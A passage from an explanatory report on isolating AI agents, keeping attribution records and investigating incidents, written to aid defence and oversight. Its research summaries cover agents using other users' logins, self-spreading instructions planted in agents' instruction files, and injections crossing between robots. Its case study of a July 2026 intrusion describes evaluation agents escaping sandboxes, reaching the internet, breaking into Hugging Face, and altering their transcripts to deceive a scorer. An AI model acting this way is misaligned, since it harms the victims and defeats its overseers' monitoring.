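A broker can't stop an agent from misusing a call it permits, so the confused deputy problem remains. Ghosh says his system controls which sites an agent can contact but not what it sends them. An approved site may also pass the data on to others. The broker can at least enforce a price limit or count the day's bookings. But it is an attractive target because it holds everyone's keys. It should therefore be a small program that accepts only a few kinds of request and doesn't use a model to decide.

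An assessor can give the broker a dummy key, have the agent make a call that uses it, and then search the sandbox's files, settings and transcripts for the key. The assessor should also request a call that the agent isn't allowed to make, and a permitted type of booking at an absurd price, such as $5,000. If the broker accepts that booking, only the model's own judgement prevents the agent from overspending like this.

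### Memory that several users share

Many agents save notes from earlier sessions. When a new task begins, software finds the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. If all users' notes are in one store, an agent working for Bob may receive a note that contains Alice's password.

*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) measured how often agents retrieve another user's login from a shared store and what they do next. The study simulated a set of apps with 99 users and put all 763 of the users' past logins into one store. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes retrieved included another user's login. The figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 configurations of the store, and only separating the store by user reduced it to zero.

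The agents rarely used these logins, so exposure alone is a poor measure of harm. Misuse became common when the researchers removed the user's own login for an app and presented another person's login as the user's. Each of the seven models tested then used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs, and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15. Some of these runs passed the benchmark's check for successful completion. Such a case would confuse an investigator. If Bob's agent used Alice's login, the app's log would show a valid login to Alice's account, although Alice had asked for nothing and Bob had not tried to get in.

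Stating the owner's name next to each login nearly eliminated misuse, which fell from 92 to 1 in 305 pairs of runs that differed only in this respect. But the names also led each model to complete three to five fewer tasks when the memory contained no wrong logins. Writing the wrong owner's name brought much of the misuse back, so the name should come from the system that authenticated the user, not from the model's guess. So and colleagues recommend names as a second layer behind access control. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which any of three access controls could block the leak: separate stores, a filter by owner, or a check on each note before the model received it.

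Even harmless notes can cause errors. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital database assistant that saves one user's explanation that "last year" means the past 12 months, then gives a wrong count to a later user who means the calendar year. In tests with GPT-4o, an older model, notes of this kind changed the results of 57 to 71% of later runs. The researchers chose notes likely to cause trouble, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer errors. Having a model clean up the notes before saving them reduced the rate from 57% to 6% for workplace chat, but only from 71% to 33% for one medical database.

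To test whether an agent keeps users' memories separate, an assessor can tell it a distinctive but harmless fact as one user, then sign in as another and ask about it. The assessor should check the full text sent to the model as well as the reply, because the agent may receive the first user's fact and not mention it.

### Messages and files that agents share

Agents that work together have to exchange messages, and a message can carry instructions from one sandbox to the next. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such instructions could spread through a chain of agents. Each agent had its own sandbox, a memory file and an instruction file called SOUL.md, which the software added to the model's input at the start of every session. The agent could edit both files, as in OpenClaw.

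The researchers put self-spreading instructions into the first agent's SOUL.md and let that agent exchange messages with a new one. The instructions also called for an action, which ranged from creating a text file that advertised a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. The researchers then erased the conversation and paired the second agent with another new one, so the instructions could persist only in files. They used a separate model to check whether each new agent had saved both the content and the directions for passing it on. After an automated search had refined the wording over many rounds, instructions for all four actions tested spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

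About 88% of the affected agents had saved the instructions in SOUL.md, and these agents passed them on in 55% of their next encounters. The rest had used other files and passed them on in only 17%, mainly because they usually didn't try. The researchers did not randomly assign agents to files, so part of the gap may have another cause. But the result is a good reason to prevent agents from editing any file that they or other agents will later read as instructions.

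Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. A short warning about self-spreading ideas in SOUL.md stopped the spread completely. Stating in the prompt that the agents were on a social network for agents also reduced infection substantially. The same attack methods failed in a simulated version of Moltbook. Papadopoulos and colleagues reasonably call the risk real but currently limited.

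The social-network result suggests that models treat a message more cautiously when they know it comes from an outsider. Wu and colleagues tested nearly the opposite case by giving models another model's unfinished harmful work as if it were their own earlier work, with the instruction "Continue". The four models took harmful actions in 40 to 95% of the 20 scenarios, compared with 0 to 5% for normal tasks. They carried out the same harmful acts less often when asked directly.

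Messages between agents should therefore be labelled with their origin. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), each message includes a claim, its source, the evidence for it and a history of the agents that passed it on. An investigator could use this history to find where a false claim entered the system. Ordinary software should fill in the sender's name and the history, because a model that rewrites a message may also change or drop its origin.

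Operators should also use a separate model call for each agent, although some systems combine agents in one call to save money. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested a system that planned for two robots in one call. An injection placed in one robot's observations affected the other robot's actions in three of five runs. Separate calls stopped this spread but did not protect a robot whose own observations contained the injection.

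An assessor can test these controls by having one agent send a message that claims to come from the coordinating agent. The recipient's software should label it with the real sender. The assessor should also try, from each agent's account, to make a harmless change to every file that other agents read as instructions. Shared accounts and work folders need the same check. Wu and colleagues found one test set-up in which separate attempts at a task used the same folder, so one could overwrite another's results.

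### What tighter isolation prevents

Each of these boundaries also blocks some useful work. A coding agent with no network can't install a missing package, and one limited to approved sites may stall overnight because nobody is there to approve a new one. An agent that can't edit its own instructions can't adapt to its user's preferences unless someone approves the change. Separate memories prevent a team's assistant from applying one colleague's correction to everyone else's work.

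| Agent's job | Isolation that suits it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hotels on the open web | New sandbox for each session, wide web access, no keys | Booking the room it finds |
| Book a room | Broker with a price limit, access to the marketplace only | Looking for a better price elsewhere |
| Fix a company's code | MicroVM for each job, approved package sites, a person reviews changes | Using unlisted software without a delay |
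| Answer a team's questions | Separate memory for each user, plus shared notes that a person has checked | Learning automatically from one user on behalf of another |

Designers can decide how strictly to isolate an agent by asking what it reads, which credentials it can use and whether anyone can undo its actions. Text from strangers is most dangerous when the agent reading it can also spend money or publish. A travel company could therefore use one agent to browse and another to book, and pass only the hotel's name, dates and price between them. A hidden sentence in a listing could still influence which hotel the browsing agent picked, but it could not reach the booking agent as an instruction.

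Separating agents also makes it easier to attribute their actions. If two agents serve the same traveller, read the same sources and have the same permissions, a shared sandbox may save memory and add little risk. But if one of them cancels a booking, the company may not be able to tell which one did it. The company should separate any agents whose actions it might later have to tell apart, even if it trusts them equally.

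## Keeping records that show which agent did what

Isolation can establish that only one agent was able to use a key, but an investigator needs records to learn what the agent did with the key and what prompted it. Most agent software writes logs, but programmers usually design them for fixing bugs, and they often lack the details needed for attribution.

### What each entry needs

Suppose the hotel sub-agent has just booked the $340 non-refundable room in Lisbon. Nine fields would let someone reconstruct the booking later.

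| Field | Entry for the booking | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | hotel-agent-1402 | Which running copy acted |
| Operator | The travel company | Who can stop the agent and answer for it |
| Principal | traveller-4821 | For whom the agent was acting |
| Model version | The exact release, and the version of the standing instructions | Which model made the choice, and whether an update had changed its behaviour |
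| Prompting input | The full text the model received, with the source of each part | Whose instruction prompted the booking |
| Tool call and result | The order sent and the marketplace's reply | Whether the booking happened, and on what terms |
| Permission used | The grant number, for hotels only, up to $350 | Whether the agent stayed within its authority |
| Parent step | The coordinating agent's entry that assigned the task | Whether the task came from another agent |
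| Time | 14:06:31 UTC | Which permission, instructions and model version were in force |

The input that prompted an agent's action takes up the most space in a record. An operator can save space by storing each hotel listing once and referring to the stored copy. A summary such as "read 12 hotel listings" would omit any hidden sentence instructing visiting agents to choose a particular room.

Ordinary software outside the agent's sandbox should write the log entries. A model may record a booking as made when it failed, and an agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of a mistake.

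The version field has to cover the agent's instructions and tools as well as its model. For each confirmed failure of a customer-service agent, *CARE* (2026) collects the complete run, the tool results, the prompt and tool definitions in force at the time, and any recent changes to them. Where possible, it replays the case and varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately. If the replay doesn't isolate a cause, the case can keep the label "unknown". Leaving a cause unknown is a good habit for investigators too, because it is easy to blame an update made just before an incident.

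*SARC* proposes a more compact record, an "attribution tuple" with six parts. For the hotel booking it would look like this:

```
chain:     traveller-4821 > coordinating-agent-7 > hotel-agent-1402
planner:   hotel-agent-1402
executor:  hotel-agent-1402
tool:      marketplace bookings page
authority: hotels only, up to $350, until 14:12
rules:     price limit checked, passed
```

The authority in the fifth line is what remains after combining the limits of everyone in the chain. The last line is worth copying because it distinguishes a check that the booking passed from one that never ran. The tuple has no field for the model version or the time, and it names the operator only if the operator is part of the chain. The full log entry in *SARC* also includes the result and the agent's state before the action, so a builder could choose to record the prompting input there.

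*SARC* also requires a coordinating agent to attach each sub-agent's log entries to its own instead of summarising them. If the coordinating agent's log records only that "the agent chose a room", nobody can later tell which agent chose it or what limit applied.

### A loan refused because of an old payslip

Even complete entries can fail to explain an incident if nothing connects them. Suppose a bank uses three agents to handle loan applications. A document agent reads payslips, a scoring agent rates the risk, and a decision agent assigns work to the other two and accepts or declines each application. The decision agent turns down a woman who earns €3,200 a month, and she complains. Each agent's records are stored separately, and all the entries are accurate.

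| Store | Reference | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Document agent | File 88213 | 10:02, payslip shows €1,900 a month |
| Document agent | File 88240 | 10:06, payslip shows €3,200 a month |
| Scoring agent | Request 5519 | 10:07, income €1,900, score 48 |
| Decision agent | Application 7034 | 10:08, score 48, minimum 60, declined |

The applicant had first uploaded a payslip from an old job and then replaced it. The three stores use different reference numbers, and many applications may have a score of 48 on a busy morning. Even if the investigator matches the right entries by their times, three explanations remain. The document agent might have sent the old figure again, the decision agent might have passed on the wrong one, or the scoring agent might have reused a figure it had saved.

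To fix this, the bank's software first creates a random number, called a trace identifier, when the application arrives and sends it with every request about that application. Each entry also gets its own number and records the number of its parent, the step that started it. The bank doesn't need to invent a format, because Trace Context, a standard from the web standards body W3C, already defines a web request header that carries both the trace identifier and the parent's number.

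Parent links alone would not solve this case, because the decision agent started every task, so all the entries would have the same parent. The agents also need to record which earlier entries supplied their data.

| Entry | Agent | Parent | Data from | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision | None | Application form | Opened the application |
| 2 | Document | 1 | First payslip | Read €1,900 |
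| 3 | Document | 1 | Second payslip | Read €3,200 |
| 4 | Scoring | 1 | Entry 2 | Gave a score of 48 |
| 5 | Decision | 1 | Entry 4 | Declined |

All five entries now have the same trace identifier, and the fourth points to the wrong payslip. The fourth entry's stored input shows that the decision agent had asked for a score based on entry 3. The scoring agent therefore used an old figure from its memory, so the bank knows which agent to repair. This works only if saved figures keep their entry numbers. The links show what the software gave the model, but they do not prove that the model relied on it.

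People also need to see the linked entries together. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that monitoring screens often show each agent's tools separately, so nobody sees the whole sequence when one agent's work triggers another's.

If the agents belong to different companies, the caller supplies the trace identifier, and a dishonest caller could attach its request to someone else's trace. The receiving service should therefore store the caller's authenticated identity next to the identifier. For payments and other serious actions, it should also require a signature that covers both the identifier and the request.

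### What three agent protocols record

In *Agent-Canary-Mas*, Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested in October how much difference such links make in three protocols that agents use to find and message one another. With Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced, agents deal with each other directly. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents in different organisations look each other up without a central directory. Ant Group's Bot Coordination Service (BCS) sends everything through a central server.

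The researchers wrote 975 pairs of tasks in healthcare, finance, logistics, research and travel. The tasks in each pair were identical except that, in one, a legitimate participant misused something it controlled, such as its public description or a reply. In one pair, a service that handled suppliers' letters advertised itself as the place to check bank account changes. The coordinating agent consulted it, and a payment agent then switched the supplier to an unauthorised account. The agents ran on OpenClaw, with each of three models in turn.

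For the runs that ended in harm, a model had to name the responsible agent, first from the protocol's own records and then with added evidence linking the agents' steps. The F1 score has a maximum of 100% and falls when the model wrongly names an agent or misses a responsible one.

| Protocol | Its own records | With cross-agent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| ANP | 0.0% | 93.9% |
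| BCS | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

ANP's own records were good evidence of who had connected and whether a call had worked, but they did not show which agent then used the answer. BCS did best because its central server logged sessions and routes, but it scored only 11.1% when the wrong participant had joined a task, because its records showed that a bot had joined but not why it had been chosen for that role. Recording that reason as well raised the score to 88.9%.

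In one finance task, a $50,000 transfer needed approval from a compliance agent. An agent called RouteAdvisor suggested a different address, and the coordinating agent treated the suggestion as an instruction. The payment's status then changed from "pending review" to "approved". A2A's records included the messages and the approval but did not link RouteAdvisor's suggestion to the unauthorised address. The added evidence showed that RouteAdvisor made the suggestion and the coordinating agent acted on it.

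These are best-case figures for a shared platform. Liu and colleagues ran all the agents themselves, so no operator could withhold or falsify records, and they excluded collusion. The added evidence also covered how each agent used the messages it received, which only the agent's operator can normally see. The result is still a strong reason to record why an agent chose a particular partner and what it did with the reply, which ordinary message logs leave out.

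### Logs that reveal tampering

After the complaint, the team that runs the bank's scoring agent might be tempted to change €1,900 to €3,200 in its entry. A tamper-evident log would expose the change because the logging software computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each entry together with the previous entry's hash.

```
hash 1 = H(entry 1)
hash 2 = H(entry 2 + hash 1)
hash 3 = H(entry 3 + hash 2)
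```

If someone edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the stored one. If they replace that hash too, the hash of entry 3 stops matching, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting an entry from the middle also breaks the chain.

Someone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recompute every hash from there on, so the chain still looks intact. They can also cut off the last few entries. To guard against both, the bank should regularly send the latest hash to somebody outside the team, such as an auditor, who stores it with the time. Any later change to the entries up to that point will then conflict with the auditor's copy. If the auditor receives a hash every hour, the team has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed.

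The hash chain can't reveal an entry that the software never wrote, or one that was false when it was written. If the scoring agent's software records an income of €3,200 while giving the model €1,900, the hashes can only show whether someone changed the false figure later. The best check is a record that another party made independently. For example, a credential broker's log might contain a call that is missing from the agent's own log, or the decision agent's copy of a reply might differ from the scoring agent's. Gaps are also easier to spot if the broker numbers each call.

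### Finding the agent that caused a failure

In the loan case, the error appeared in the decision agent's refusal, but the scoring agent caused it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the decisive error from the steps that carry it forward and from the symptom that people notice.

In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a team of agents had to find which US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The agent that misread the result caused the failure, even if another agent wrote the final answer.

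Later checks may not catch an earlier agent's error. In a trip-planning case from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent recorded nightly room prices as totals for two nights. Another agent later corrected a mistake in the food and activities budget but left the lodging total unchanged. Under the benchmark's rules, the blame goes to whoever introduced the error. If an agent carried out an instruction that was already wrong, the instruction is the cause.

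Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) started research on automating this search with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems. For each failure, three experts identified the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their initial labels. The researchers then had models read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. The best accuracies were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for finding the exact step.

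| Test | Failures | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best in 2025 | 184, from ordinary runs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA in 2026 | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA in 2026 | 300, with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, its own method in 2026 | 1,140, from long ordinary runs | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The 2026 results on Who&When come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose method maps how each step used earlier ones and traces errors along those links. Part of the improvement since 2025 is due to better models. When Deng and colleagues reran the old halving method with Qwen3.8-Max, it found the exact step in 37.5% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reading the whole log at once, came within three steps of the error in 72.8% of cases, slightly more often than DeFA did with any model. That might be enough for an investigator who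 plans to read the surrounding steps, though many of these runs have fewer than ten steps.

High scores on planted errors can overstate how well a method finds natural ones. According to *ReCast* (2026), the Who&When Pro benchmark was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. This gives reliable labels, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program that compares the wording of log entries. It found the exact step at fault in 90.9% of the planted cases but only 27.1% of natural failures in another benchmark, TraceElephant. TraceElephant's runs are also longer and gave the program far fewer examples to learn from, so planting explains only part of the gap.

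The results on long runs are the best guide to what an operator can expect. LongRCA's runs average 156 steps, and the error typically comes 48 steps before the end. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) did about as well as the benchmark's own method and found the exact step in 23.6% of cases. Always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would identify the right agent 40.3% of the time, so identifying it 51.1% of the time is a modest improvement. Before experts settled their differences, two human annotators labelling the same run agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the step 40.3% of the time.

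CoLFA works backwards from the final result through recorded hand-offs and through numbers or phrases that recur in different agents' entries. Luo and colleagues found that, on long runs, the same model was 23.6% accurate with CoLFA and 19.3% accurate when given the full log. Explicit links like those in the loan example should help such tools, which would no longer have to infer where a figure came from. However, Guo and colleagues found that tracing links alone had mixed effects on accuracy, and that also checking how each agent had used its information added 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

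An operator can use these tools to decide which log entries to read first, but they are not currently accurate enough to decide which company pays for a mistake. They also assume the log is accurate and look for honest errors in failed tasks, so they may miss a fraud that an agent completes successfully.

### Watching agents while they act

A platform can also use records to intervene before the harm is complete. The booking marketplace could start by counting bookings, cancellations and refused requests for each operator as well as for each agent, because an operator can get around per-agent limits by running more agents. It should compare each operator's totals with their usual levels, because ninety cancellations in an hour may be normal for a large agency during an airline strike.

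To find operators who spread their activity over several accounts, the marketplace can look for accounts that share a payment card, signing key, recovery email address or network address, or that post nearly identical text at similar times. Some of these links are weak. Thousands of unrelated agents may run in the same cloud data centre, and customers of one travel company may send almost the same messages because they use the same software. A shared signing key is good evidence of common control, but a shared network address might justify only a closer look. Before suspending a group of accounts, the marketplace should have at least two independent links.

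The events that deserve an urgent alert differ by protocol. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, misleading content on ANP reached the receiving agent in 89 to 97% of tests but changed the outcome in only 7 to 19% of those cases. Attempts to misdirect a task on ANP or BCS succeeded less often, in 48 to 67% of tests, but changed the outcome in at least 93% of the successful cases. On A2A, misleading content was more damaging than task misdirection. A platform should therefore run its own tests before deciding which events to treat as urgent.

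Software can stop some actions without waiting for a person. Liu and colleagues added a check at hand-offs that could restrict or reject a message if its sender lacked authority for the proposed use. On finance tasks, this cut the rate of successful attacks from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those that caused harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. The share of test pairs in which both versions finished also fell, from 99.8% to 95.1%, so the check interrupted some legitimate work.

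All other alerts should go to a named person who is on duty and has the authority to stop the agent. People can miss alerts, as happened at OpenAI in the July intrusion into Hugging Face, and a shared inbox makes it easy for everyone to assume that someone else is dealing with them. The person on duty needs several ways to intervene, such as pausing one instance, revoking a grant or suspending all of an operator's agents. Before shutting an agent down, they should save its memory and current input, because restarting it may erase the evidence of what prompted the act.

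Consent fatigue affects these reviewers too, and Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack that works even when no reviewer is present. Someone submits a dangerous request on a Friday evening, knowing that the system will approve it automatically after two hours. Their catalogue of threats began as an AI-generated list, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but the remedy is simple. A request that nobody answers should expire without approval, which is also the rule in *SARC*.

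Having too few reviewers can cause long delays. Suppose two reviewers each need six minutes per alert on average, as in the simulation in *SARC*. If eight alerts an hour arrive at random, the standard formula for queues gives an average wait of about one minute. With nineteen an hour, which the two could just about handle if the alerts arrived evenly, the average wait is about 55 minutes. A platform that can't hire more reviewers should reduce the number of alerts or pause the flagged action until someone answers.

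### Retention, privacy and the EU's rules

Operators often discover incidents late. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 90 days, it could not have found the January security-test incident that its first search missed. But complete records of what agents read and wrote are also a risk to the people the agents serve. Someone who read the traveller's log might learn her medical needs, her budget and when her home will be empty.

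A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for some months and the identifiers, times, permissions and hashes for longer. Software should remove passwords and keys before it writes an entry, and a second log should record who reads the first. Few employees need to see the full text, and most alerts don't require it.

Deleting personal data from a tamper-evident log would break the chain of hashes. The operator can avoid this by encrypting the text of each entry with a separate key and computing the hashes from the encrypted text. Destroying a key then makes its entry unreadable but leaves the chain intact. The operator must suspend deletion for any records that an open investigation needs.

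The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the Act would probably cover the bank's loan agents, but normally not an agent that books hotels. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which supports having a named person for alerts.

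As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Companies that plan to use the extra time should check the dates in the final amended text.

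The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. For other high-risk systems, it requires logs that help identify risks and monitor how the system works, but does not mention trace identifiers or links between agents. The bank could therefore argue that its three separate stores met the logging duty, even though the records in them did not show why it had refused the loan.

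## A worked case: the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Shared credentials, weak isolation and mishandled alerts all contributed. Hugging Face soon recognised that the intruder was a system of agents, but didn't know whose they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know they were responsible. OpenAI was operator, principal and vendor at once, so it held most of the records that are usually spread across several parties. It still took nine days from the first theft of secrets to connect its agents to the intrusion.

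The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent is given software with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in sandboxes with no direct internet access. Each agent was meant to work alone.

### One credential for many agents

According to OpenAI's August technical report, the sandboxes could reach an internal copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Agents could install software from it without contacting the internet themselves. Many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential, so it could not show which agent had written a file there.

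On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, until agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The shared credential already let them write files, so they did not need to break anything. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them make Artifactory send web requests for them, which gave them internet access.

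A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run used a different flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential and created administrator accounts. Heavy agent activity then crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and removed the shared credential from new workloads. These changes also erased the message board.

Removing the shared credential did not give each agent its own identity. The agents had all used the same credential for Artifactory. On 8 July, they found that they could create folders in the rebuilt Artifactory without logging in, and they used the folder names as messages.

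*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents ran into this problem themselves. The three researchers, from the evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, carried out their investigation at OpenAI's offices. On 13 July, one agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began publishing public keys and signing important messages. At least 19 agents posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. But nothing proved that an agent's first key belonged to that agent, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

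### The warnings before the intrusion

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
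| 5 July | Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs of an administrator-level compromise of Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the flaw |
| 7 July | OpenAI had put its repairs in place | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC the next day |

On 27 June, responders attributed the scan to the right evaluation and knew that its agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI has since begun to define which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation, which suggests that the on-call staff had no clear rule to apply.

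In July, OpenAI responded mainly by repairing the flaws in Artifactory, which was necessary but did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's internal research model had been in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were available, and agents running on that model built the new board on 8 July. Erasing the old messages could not remove what the model had learned. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have prompted an earlier response.

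### Two investigations of one intrusion

The table gives both companies' timelines, with times in UTC.

| July | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Agents find 14 working user credentials in a public dataset | Agents share the credentials on the message board |
| 11 | Agents extract secrets from a production server at 04:38 and run their first commands at 16:07 | No one detects the attack |
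| 12 | Agents gain administrator-level access to groups of servers | Many of the agents' runs end at about 01:30, for unknown reasons |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access | Agents regain administrator control of Artifactory |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source | |
| 17 | | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
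| 19 | | An alert at 12:03 leads OpenAI to start stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| 20 | Hugging Face compares evidence with OpenAI | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 | | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that it used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own machines. The analysis did not identify the model behind the intrusion or the operator. Hugging Face reported the incident to law enforcement and wrote that the attacker might have used either a jailbroken commercial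 model or a downloadable one.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises Hugging Face's later technical account as covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 7,677 of them on 11 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems from 11 July. Hugging Face's account probably starts earlier because it includes preparation elsewhere. On 9 July, agents broke into a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and later used it as a base for the attack.

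When the two companies spoke on 17 July, OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible victim. Two days later, agents triggered an alert at OpenAI by attacking the company's own infrastructure, which was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to discover its role.

### The evidence that joined them

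OpenAI's investigators traced an earlier attack on Artifactory to files on an outside storage service, which the technical report calls Organization 1. The agents had been storing stolen credentials and attack tools in one customer's account there. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, which Willison (2026) picks out as his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

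This match alone was only suggestive. Hugging Face had replaced two of the credentials after finding that an attacker had taken them. An unrelated attacker could also have found these two if they were among the user credentials already exposed online, but coincidence would be much less likely if they were secrets from inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face had found the same Organization 1 account in its own investigation. This was stronger evidence, since two unrelated attackers were unlikely to pick the same account in the same week. It was still not proof, because the account's password or key had leaked in a public archive of pasted text. The account was also weak evidence of who the operator was, because its owner was another victim, whom an investigator might easily have blamed.

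The third item was the hostname of OpenAI's internal Artifactory server, which appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. It was the only one of the three that pointed directly to OpenAI. An attacker could have planted the name to mislead investigators, but would first have had to learn it. Investigators also could not tell from the hostname whether an agent, an employee or an intruder in OpenAI's network had carried out the attack.

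Together, the three items made a coincidence very unlikely. An unrelated attacker would have needed the same credentials, the same storage account and the name of an internal OpenAI server, all within a few days. But the items were not fully independent, because OpenAI had found the credentials in that storage account. An intruder who controlled OpenAI's research systems could also have left all three traces.

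The agents' transcripts are the best evidence against that possibility, because they record both the agents' actions and the reasoning behind them. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts for the agents that wrote a random sample of 100 messages from the board. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of the messages, and probably the agent behind six more. This was easier than finding the cause of a failed task, because a transcript usually contains the text of each message its agent sent. Only OpenAI had the transcripts, so Hugging Face could not have done the same.

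### Transcripts that agents had altered

Some of the transcripts contained false entries. Agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they got their flags, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine and replaced part of the software that ran their commands. A transcript could then show one command while the machine ran another. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

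Wijk and colleagues found altered results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the alterations were small, obvious tests, though more careful falsification would have been harder to spot. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless the monitors use a different log. The case also shows that keeping the logging software out of an agent's reach doesn't keep false results out of the log if the agent controls the program that supplies them.

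The review also has limits. The researchers had six days on site and far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not catch it lying but could not rule out that it had. OpenAI also set the period they could examine and could redact non-public information. The researchers say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they note otherwise.

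### Separating the two models

OpenAI could tell the models' roles apart because it knew which model each run used. The internal research model, which the company never intended to release, carried out the main compromise. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, had a smaller part. One agent running on it repeated an existing attack on a different Hugging Face server. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one.

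Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 10% of the transcripts (122 of 1,196) in a search for agents that had used the message board. This suggests that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol were less likely than those on the internal model to join the attack once they had found the board.

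Hugging Face would have struggled to make this distinction from its own logs. For example, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent read ten protected rows of data with a credential from the message board, and agents running on either model could have used the same credential.

Knowing the model's name also does little to help assess the risk to OpenAI's customers, because these agents ran without the usual safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and standing instructions.

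### An attack that the operator did not intend

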